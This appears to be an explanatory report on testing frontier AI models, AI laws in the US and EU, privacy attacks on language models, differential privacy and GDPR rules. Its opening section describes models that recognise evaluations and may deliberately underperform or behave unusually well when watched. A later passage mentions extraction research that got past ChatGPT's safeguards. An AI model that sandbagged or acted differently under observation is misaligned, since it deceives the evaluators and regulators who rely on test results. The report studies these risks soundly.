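A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing. Those models are now well over a year old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more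 common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Test results can mislead if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. It could deliberately underperform on a dangerous task because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions, or behave unusually well in a test of its honesty because it expects someone to read the transcript. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or train it briefly on the task to make underperforming harder. None of these methods fully solves the problem, and more capable models will probably detect subtler clues.

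A clean result on a dangerous capability test deserves more suspicion than a bad one, because the model may have hidden its ability. This is a problem because developers want to use clean results as grounds for release. The concern matters little for Zero Energy, since a model that wins every run can't have been hiding its ability to win.

### What companies have promised

For several years, these tests happened mainly because companies had said they would run them. A company safety framework typically lists a few severe threats, sets capability thresholds for each and specifies the safeguards the company will put in place when a model crosses one. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs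 them during development, because somebody could steal it or it could do harm inside the company.

The benefit is that the company writes down its limits before it sees the results, much as the CV supplier should fix its acceptance criterion in advance. The weakness is that the same company picks the threats, designs most of the tests, judges the results and earns the money from a release. It can also rewrite the document. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promises to announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

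Outside testing helps somewhat, but the schedule can be tight. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model roughly a week later, which left time to warn the company but very little time to debate the findings. AISI published its report about two weeks after the launch.

### State and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. It requires large frontier developers, those that train models using the most computing power and earn more than $500 million a year, to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion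 of damage, where the model, for example, gave expert help with a weapon or carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

SB 53 doesn't specify which tests to run or what score is too dangerous. It penalizes a company for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it. This might tempt companies to promise less, because modest promises carry less risk of a penalty. But outsiders can now compare the frameworks, and a weak one is embarrassing for the company that wrote it.

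New York's RAISE Act works in a similar way and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who will have to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, which hardly seems enough to decide whether a launch goes ahead. Illinois will add compulsory outside audits from 2028. Congress could still override some of these state requirements. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

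The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the tests themselves. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks they find. A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties are separate from the high-risk rules that the EU postponed. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

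A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

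The code also expects testers to work at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and to guard against models that deliberately underperform. Signatories generally need independent outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. On paper, this is the most complete set of testing duties anywhere, but developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, as they do under the Act's high-risk rules.

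### The US framework and the licensing dispute

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) told US federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

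The order says that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal commentary site, argued that the order couldn't have authorised one anyway, because it invoked no law allowing this and the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, which it said was at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

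That article, from a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every company has now seen what can happen to a developer that displeases the government. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), reaches much the same view. Its author had called the order an involuntary preapproval system when President Trump signed it, and considered the June events proof of that.

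The critics have the stronger argument about June and July. A company that can't launch until officials agree needs permission, even if the document uses another word for it. But the power came from export law, not the order, so Just Security's reading of the order could also be right. The Center for American Progress objects largely to the lack of rules. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

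Secrecy makes it hard to say how the system works now. The Trump administration finalised its AI testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it had not released the text. In November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a lawsuit. Keeping the test tasks secret is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models on them, but it is much harder to see why the procedure and the companies' rights should be secret too.

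*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that outsiders still can't answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that they can still share models with Britain, at least.

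## How models leak personal data, and the techniques that limit it

A language model trained on the retail chain's old CVs can give away some of the information in applicants' files without a break-in, because anyone who can use the model can question it. It may repeat text from its training data, or reveal that a particular person's record was in that data. People can also use a model to infer private facts from harmless-looking text, whether or not the model saw that text in training. Differential privacy, the best-understood technical protection, limits leaks from training data but doesn't prevent this kind of inference.

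### Repeating training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in large amounts of text. Sometimes it learns a passage so well that it can reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Getting the model to output that passage is called extraction. In a common test, researchers give the model 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it continues with the next 50.

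In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from a model without needing to know any of it beforehand. They had the model generate a great deal of text, then used statistical filters to pick out what it had probably memorised. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that this early work recovered hundreds of verbatim passages, some of them rare and sensitive. Milad Nasr and colleagues later extracted gigabytes of training data from various models and found a way past ChatGPT's safeguards, according to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025).

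Extracting personal data can take very little skill. Researchers in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted the open model GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with a blank email header. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers checked the addresses against that data because a model asked for an email address will nearly always write something that looks like one. GPT-J is an old model, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current products leak.

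Matching a model's output to its training data can still overstate memorisation, because a good model will predict some text correctly without having seen it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages it was trained on and similar passages it had never seen. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were good prediction rather than memorisation.

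Cooper and colleagues also found memorisation that ordinary extraction would miss. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage from a book could be evidence of memorisation, because comparable text outside the training data had an even lower probability. Nobody could run the model often enough to see it produce such a passage, so a failed extraction attempt doesn't prove that a model has memorised nothing. This matters for the legal question of whether a model is anonymous.

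### Revealing whose records were used

The mere presence of a record in the training data can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a man's record was included learns his diagnosis. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced this attack, called membership inference. The attacker trains imitation models with and without the record, compares their outputs, and checks which pattern the real model fits. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), the attack has become harder because larger models train on more data and make fewer passes over it, so each record affects the model less.

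Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested how well an attacker with a lot of computing power could tell whether a text was in a model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most attacks used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a pool of web text. In typical training conditions, the attacks' AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis alarm, stayed below 0.7. Guessing would give 0.5.

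Some records can be identified more reliably than that average suggests. Of the 1,000 records that one attack flagged most strongly, 713 were in the training set, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Yet the researchers couldn't extract any of them in a realistic number of tries. Even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A developer therefore has to test for membership inference separately from extraction, because an attacker can still infer that a record was in the training data even if the model never repeats it.

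Repeating data during training increases the risk. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A hospital that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing one further) on a small set of records may make several passes over them, so those records are probably at greater risk than these averages suggest. However, few attackers can afford to train dozens of copies of a large commercial model.

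### Working out facts nobody stated

People who post under invented names usually assume that nobody will bother to work out who they are. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested that assumption on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers. A model summarised each person's posts, including facts it had inferred about their life and career. The researchers then removed names, handles and identifying links from the summary and gave it to an AI agent, a model that can carry out web searches and other steps by itself.

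The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67% of the targets. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Of the answers it gave, 90% were right. Studies of this kind report both percentages, calling the first recall and the second precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The measured recall probably overstates how often the agent would identify people who try to stay hidden, because everyone in the sample had been willing to show their real name. A harder test used partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists, judging by the researchers' own checks. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, and that the main change is the lower cost. This is still a big change, since most people have been safe only because nobody would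 spend hours identifying them.

The attack would work even if the model had memorised nothing about its targets, because the clues are in their own posts and on the open web, so protecting the training data can't prevent it. A developer can try to make the model refuse such searches, but attackers can split the job into innocent-looking steps.

### Differential privacy and a noisy count

Differential privacy requires the result of a computation to be almost as likely without any one person's data as with it. The standard definition appears in Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that NIST finalised in March 2025 with more precise wording. A randomised computation *M* satisfies the definition if

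Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every set of possible results *S* and every pair of datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one person's data. The parameter epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely a result can become when that person's data goes in or comes out. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the ε limit fails, and the simplest methods set it to zero.

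Suppose the retail chain wants to publish how many people applied for its supervisor jobs, and the true number is 312. If Maria's current boss suspects that she applied and knows about the other 311 applicants, an exact count would confirm that she did.

The chain can use the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to the count. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε, and its probability density at *x* is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|*x*|). Small amounts of noise are therefore more likely than large ones. If the chain chooses ε = 1 and the noise comes out at 1.4, it publishes 313.4.

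The boss now has two possible explanations. If Maria applied, the noise was 1.4, and if she didn't, it was 2.4. The published figure is more likely if she applied, by a factor of

e^(−1.4) / e^(−2.4) = e ≈ 2.72.

No published figure could favour either explanation by a factor of more than 2.72, because the two amounts of noise always differ by exactly 1. If the boss started at even odds, the odds are now 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%. In general, when δ is zero, an observer who starts at even odds can end up at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain.

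| ε | Error in the published count, 95% of the time | Highest certainty that Maria applied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | up to 30 | 52% |
| 1 | up to 3 | 73% |
| 2 | up to 1.5 | 88% |
| 8 | up to 0.4 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the noise provides almost no protection, because rounding the published number to the nearest whole number gives the true count about 98% of the time.

The limit also depends on the boss's starting suspicion. A boss who began with a 1% suspicion could reach at most 2.7% at ε = 1, but 97% at ε = 8. These limits don't prevent conclusions that don't depend on Maria's data. If the chain's figures showed that nearly everyone at her shop had applied, her boss could guess that she had too, and could have made the same guess if the chain had deleted her application.

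A large δ can make the guarantee useless even when ε is small. Near and Darais point out that a program could pick one person at random from *n* people, publish that person's entire record, and still satisfy the definition if δ exceeded 1/*n*. With 6,000 applicants, a δ of 0.001 would allow this. Companies therefore usually set δ far below 1/*n*.

### How the loss adds up

If the chain publishes the same count every month with fresh noise, Maria's boss can average the figures. The noise gradually cancels out and the average moves towards 312.

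Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the epsilons. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1. Eight monthly releases at ε = 1 have a total of at most 8, which raises the limit on the boss's certainty from 73% after one release to 99.97%. An organisation can set a maximum total in advance, known as a privacy budget, and stop publishing once it is reached. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a new statistic afterwards, but older methods such as removing names offer no comparable way to tell when an organisation has released too much.

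### Training a model privately

Training a model resembles publishing a long series of statistics about the training data. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient for each example in a batch, meaning the change in the model's parameters that would make it predict that example better. The program then adjusts the model using the average of these gradients. An unusual CV can produce a very large gradient, which is one way a model comes to memorize it.

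The standard private version, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, changes the procedure in two places and keeps a running account:

1. The program clips each example's gradient. If the maximum length is 1 and an odd CV produces a gradient of length 20, the program divides it by 20.
2. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise, scaled to the largest contribution that any one example can make. The model then learns from this noisy total.
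3. After each step, it updates the total privacy loss. Simply adding the epsilons would give a uselessly high figure, so the accounting uses tighter mathematics. It takes advantage of the fact that each batch is a random sample and most examples are absent from any one step.

Large batches make this workable because the noise only has to hide one example's contribution, so the model can still learn a pattern that thousands of examples share.

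Google used this method for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

Google then tested about a million training samples for extraction and found no memorisation, even when it counted near-copies. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount. Extraction tests can miss memorised text, as Cooper and colleagues' results show, but here the result is consistent with a mathematical guarantee.

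### What it costs in accuracy

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the private model, puts the model's usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the private model scored 11%, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 40%. On a set of easy science questions, the scores were 52% and 71%. Sinha and McKenna also found that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise choose.

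The worst losses are in factual knowledge. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of claims by VaultGemma, a differentially private model, were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, even though it was released in 2019, before any of the reference articles were written. VaultGemma filled gaps in its knowledge with false statements, which is a bigger problem than leaving the information out.

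In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts. At ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn even the facts it was shown 900 times. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2 with far larger batches. Still, the experiment shows how hard it is to teach a model a rare fact without exposing that fact. The resulting loss of accuracy can be greater for minorities.

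In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of a model privately trained from scratch, and no better one seems to have replaced it. Private fine-tuning is more practical, because the model has already learned language and general facts from other data. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on new articles, its accuracy on science topics rose from 52.1% to 56.1% without privacy and to 53.5% at ε = 8, about a third of the gain.

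Fine-tuning this way can greatly improve privacy. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that after private fine-tuning on clinical notes, GPT-2 predicted its training notes and unseen notes almost equally well, which gives an attacker very little evidence of which notes were used in training. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had already memorised someone's phone number, private fine-tuning won't remove it.

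### Filtering, deduplication and unlearning

Most developers rely on less demanding measures. One is to filter personal information out of the data before training, which Google also did to some extent for VaultGemma. Software can find phone numbers and email addresses fairly easily, but has much more trouble recognising every combination of details that points to one person. Near and Darais cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that birth date, gender and postcode are enough to single out 87% of Americans. The agent identified two-thirds of the Hacker News users even though their names and links had been removed.

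Deduplication reduces memorisation by removing repeated copies of the same text from the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* reports that memorisation increases with repetition, model size and prompt length. Deduplication does little for a passage that appears only once and doesn't guarantee privacy, but it is inexpensive and adds no noise, so developers rarely have a good reason to skip it.

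Unlearning deals with data already used to train a model. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) gives the EU's "right to be forgotten" as one reason developers need it. The retail chain can delete Maria's CV from a database, but a trained model has no separate file for her. Retraining the model without her CV would remove the CV's influence, but this is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model.

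The evidence that unlearned data stays removed is weak. Tu, Hu and Ma (2025) say in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that reliably evaluating these methods remains an open question. A common test runs a membership attack after the deletion to see whether the deleted records still look like training data. In audits on a set of images and on Shakespeare's text, methods with mathematical guarantees performed well. Popular shortcuts performed badly, including training the model to get the deleted examples wrong and training it further on everything else. Those tests were small, and large language models may behave differently. For now, a company that tells Maria it has removed her CV from a large model should be able to explain how it checked.

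### How a stated guarantee can mislead

A software company may tell the retail chain that its product "uses differential privacy", which could mean many different things. NIST published its guidance to help organisations judge such claims, including promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the data.

The value of ε is the easiest thing to check. Near and Darais describe a rough consensus that 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, and note that many real systems use values up to 20. A high value means that the guarantee itself offers little reassurance. It doesn't prove that a system leaks, since actual attacks may fall well short of the mathematical limit.

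A low ε can also be misleading, depending on what the guarantee covers. Near and Darais imagine a coffee stand where one customer bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes sold in a month. If the guarantee covers single purchases, it hides whether she bought 610 or 611, but an observer may still learn that she buys a great many. Protecting single taxi trips can likewise leave a passenger's home address exposed. Near and Darais call what the guarantee covers the "unit of privacy" and consider it in many ways more important than ε. *We Need a Standard* (2025) found that public registries of differentially private systems don't always state it clearly.

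VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each training sequence rather than each person. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. For a short document that appears seven times, the epsilons add up to 14, which allows odds of about 1.2 million to one. The real leak is probably far smaller, since Google found no memorisation, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model can generally provide information that appears in many sequences, and write that protecting each user would be better where data clearly belongs to particular people. The retail chain's application files are that kind of data, and some people apply more than once.

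Companies can also report a smaller ε by choosing a larger δ. In an example from the NIST draft, the same protection can be reported as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A customer who sees only the ε values would think the first guarantee is much stronger.

Even an accurate privacy guarantee covers only the release it describes. It doesn't protect against a thief who copies the raw files or a colleague who carelessly reveals information from them. If the chain publishes its noisy count of 313.4 and a manager then mentions in a newsletter that 312 people applied, Maria's boss can use the exact figure instead of the noisy one.

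## Privacy assessments and data rules in law

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about the people in its training data, but the law determines whether the developer was allowed to use their data. If the retail chain also hires in the European Union, it must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018. Most GDPR duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The chain is the controller for the applicants' files, and the supplier becomes a controller too if it uses those files to train its own models.

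### A European impact assessment

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a planned use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Three uses always need one: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The screening program falls under the first because it scores applicants and rejects many automatically. For less obvious cases, European regulators have published nine warning signs, such as scoring people or using new technology, and they generally expect an assessment when two apply.

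The chain must finish the assessment before it starts using the program. The document needs at least four parts:

1. A description of the planned processing and its purpose, such as which parts of a CV the program reads and how long the supplier keeps a copy.
2. An analysis of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If the program also searches applicants' social media posts, the chain has to explain why their CVs aren't enough.
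3. An analysis of the risks to applicants, including discrimination and lost jobs as well as leaks.
4. The measures that will reduce those risks.

Writing this down can expose problems the chain hadn't noticed. For example, the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and no recruiter reads the CVs the program rejects. The chain could have recruiters review the rejections, with real authority to overturn them, but the reviews would take up much of the time it hoped to save.

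If the chain has a data protection officer (an in-house privacy adviser, compulsory for some organisations), it must ask for that person's advice. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of applicants or their representatives. It doesn't have to publish the result.

Most assessments never reach a regulator. The chain has to consult one only if a high risk would remain after its safeguards, and must do so before it starts processing. The regulator normally has eight weeks to reply, or 14 in a complex case, and it can give advice, demand changes or ban the processing. The weakness is that the chain first judges the remaining risk itself, and if it rates that risk "medium", the regulator will probably never see the assessment. Skipping a required assessment can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

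### Purpose, quantity and legal basis

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires an organisation to collect personal data for a stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. Maria sent the chain her CV because she wanted a supervisor's job. Training a program to judge future applicants is a different purpose, so the chain would have to show that the two are compatible. That depends on how closely they are linked, what Maria could expect and how the new use might affect her. Selling her CV to a company that trains general-purpose models would be much harder to defend.

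Data minimisation means using only the personal data that the purpose requires. This is hard to apply to machine learning because developers often can't tell which data will help until they have trained the model. Developers may use large datasets, but they must justify the size. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) advises them to examine how much personal data a developer uses and whether a less intrusive method would work. One suggestion is to replace real names and email addresses with fake ones before training a language model, since the model rarely needs the real ones.

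The organisation also needs one of six legal bases. Consent is the most familiar, but applicants who fear rejection can hardly refuse freely, and developers can't ask permission from everyone who has ever posted on the web. They therefore often rely on "legitimate interests", which has a three-step test. The developer must identify a lawful, specific and real interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that people's own interests and rights don't outweigh it.

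The third step depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB lists measures that can help a developer pass it, including offering an unconditional opt-out before training, waiting between collecting data and using it so that people have time to object, and excluding websites that refuse scraping (automated copying of their pages).

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong incentive to argue that a finished model is only a collection of numbers. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether finished models are always anonymous. The EDPB said they aren't, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when the model isn't designed to reveal it.

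A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data of any person in the training data directly from the model. It must also be very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the available technology. A model that anyone can download therefore usually needs stronger evidence that it is anonymous than one that only a company's own staff can access.

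The words "reasonably likely" make the test less strict than it first appears. A regulator might disregard memorised passages that are as hard to extract as some that Cooper and colleagues found, at least until someone finds an easier attack. But the test protects every individual, so a model with a low average leak rate can still fail if a few unusual records are easy to extract. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", and regulators have to decide case by case.

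### Using a model with unlawful training data

The supplier might have trained its model on CVs it had no right to use. The consequences for the chain depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, and the supplier keeps using the model itself, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. An order to delete the data would normally stop the supplier from processing it further.

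If the chain uses the supplier's model, it must itself check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The EDPB expects a more thorough check when the risks are higher. High-risk systems under the AI Act will come with a declaration that they comply with EU privacy law, but the EDPB doesn't regard this as conclusive, since developers write it themselves.

If the supplier has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model, and the earlier breach shouldn't make later use unlawful. This looks rather generous to a company that took people's data without a legal basis, but regulators can still act against the original training. Their powers include fines and orders to erase some or all of the dataset, or the model itself, if that is proportionate. In deciding whether to order erasure, they may consider whether retraining would fix the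 problem.

### Proposed changes to the European rules

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The package's changes to the AI Act, including the delay for high-risk systems, are already law, but the privacy changes aren't. EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and negotiations over the final text can begin only after that.

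The member states want a new article confirming that developers and deployers may process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests. KIberblick says many companies already do this, although its legality is disputed. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Commission had proposed that data wouldn't always count as personal even if it could be used to identify someone, but the member states rejected this more radical idea. The change could also have weakened the EDPB's anonymity test, because the test considers what other people could do with a model.

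The campaign group noyb still objects strongly, and its *AI* (2026) describes the member states' position as "digital expropriation" that would create huge loopholes for AI companies. A November article in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, covers a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used their right to see their data to defend their rights at work.

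### California's assessments

California has the most detailed American rules of this kind, and Colorado has a separate law on automated decisions. California's privacy law covers for-profit businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households in certain ways, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Unlike most US state privacy laws, it also protects job applicants and employees.

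A covered business must carry out a risk assessment before it sells or shares personal data, processes most kinds of sensitive data, or uses automated technology for major decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare. Training a system to make such decisions also requires one. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the report must record the planned safeguards, whether the business will go ahead, and who reviewed or approved the assessment. Recording managers' names may make them more careful about approving it.

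The business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) and Skadden (2025), a law firm, give the main dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | New covered activities need an assessment |
| 1 January 2027 | Businesses must follow the rules on automated decisions |
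| 31 December 2027 | Assessments are due for activities that began before 2026 |
| 1 April 2028 | Businesses make their first filing, for 2026 and 2027 |

According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the California filing contains a contact, the period covered, the number of assessments, the categories of personal data, a statement that the business completed the assessments, and the name and title of the person submitting it. The full reports stay with the business unless the regulator or the state's attorney general asks for them. California therefore receives a statement from every covered business that it has done its assessments, which European regulators generally don't receive. But California doesn't require businesses to consult the regulator when a high risk remains, as European law does.

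From January 2027, the chain must also tell Californian applicants before it uses the program to make hiring decisions without real human involvement, and explain the program's role if they ask. Applicants can generally opt out, but a business doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human who can change the decision. Another exception covers some hiring tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate, which gives the chain a practical reason to keep evidence from a bias audit.

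### Italy's case against OpenAI

The best-known European enforcement case over a language model began with a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It suspended the ban in April after OpenAI agreed to cooperate, but kept investigating.

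In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It accused the company of failing to report the data breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, explaining its data use poorly, having no system to check users' ages, and not running an information campaign the Garante had ordered earlier.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on any of those accusations. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. But the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before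 the Garante's decision, so the court held that the case should have moved to Ireland.

The Garante had sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The court rejected this distinction, partly because a regulator would have to examine the accusations in detail to decide whether it had jurisdiction over them. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a paper by legal scholars, criticises the ruling because the court never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before the Irish establishment existed. If Ireland can't punish it, perhaps nobody can. About a dozen European regulators are investigating the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, for example, and on the paper's reading of the ruling, DeepSeek could end every pending case by opening an EU office shortly before the first fine.

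The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried, and in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) it expects the Irish regulator to take up the accusations. The court's rule is easy to apply, but it lets a company change its regulator after an investigation has begun, which seems a serious flaw even if Ireland does act. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written just after the ruling, counts only one European fine over generative AI, the Italian one, and "zero survivors".

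Few GDPR cases end in a fine. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites EDPB figures showing that only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 did. Many cases are minor or end in other ways, so the figure doesn't measure how often regulators ignored breaches. Still, a company deciding whether to pay for a thorough assessment may well take the low rate into account.

### Orders to delete models in the United States

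The US has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and enforces a law on children's data. In several settlements it has made companies delete models as well as data.

The photo storage company Everalbum told users it would delete their photos if they closed their accounts, but it kept many of them. It also used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face data it had taken without proper consent, and the models it had built with users' photos, but it paid no fine. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms it had built with data that its weight-loss app collected from children without their parents' permission.

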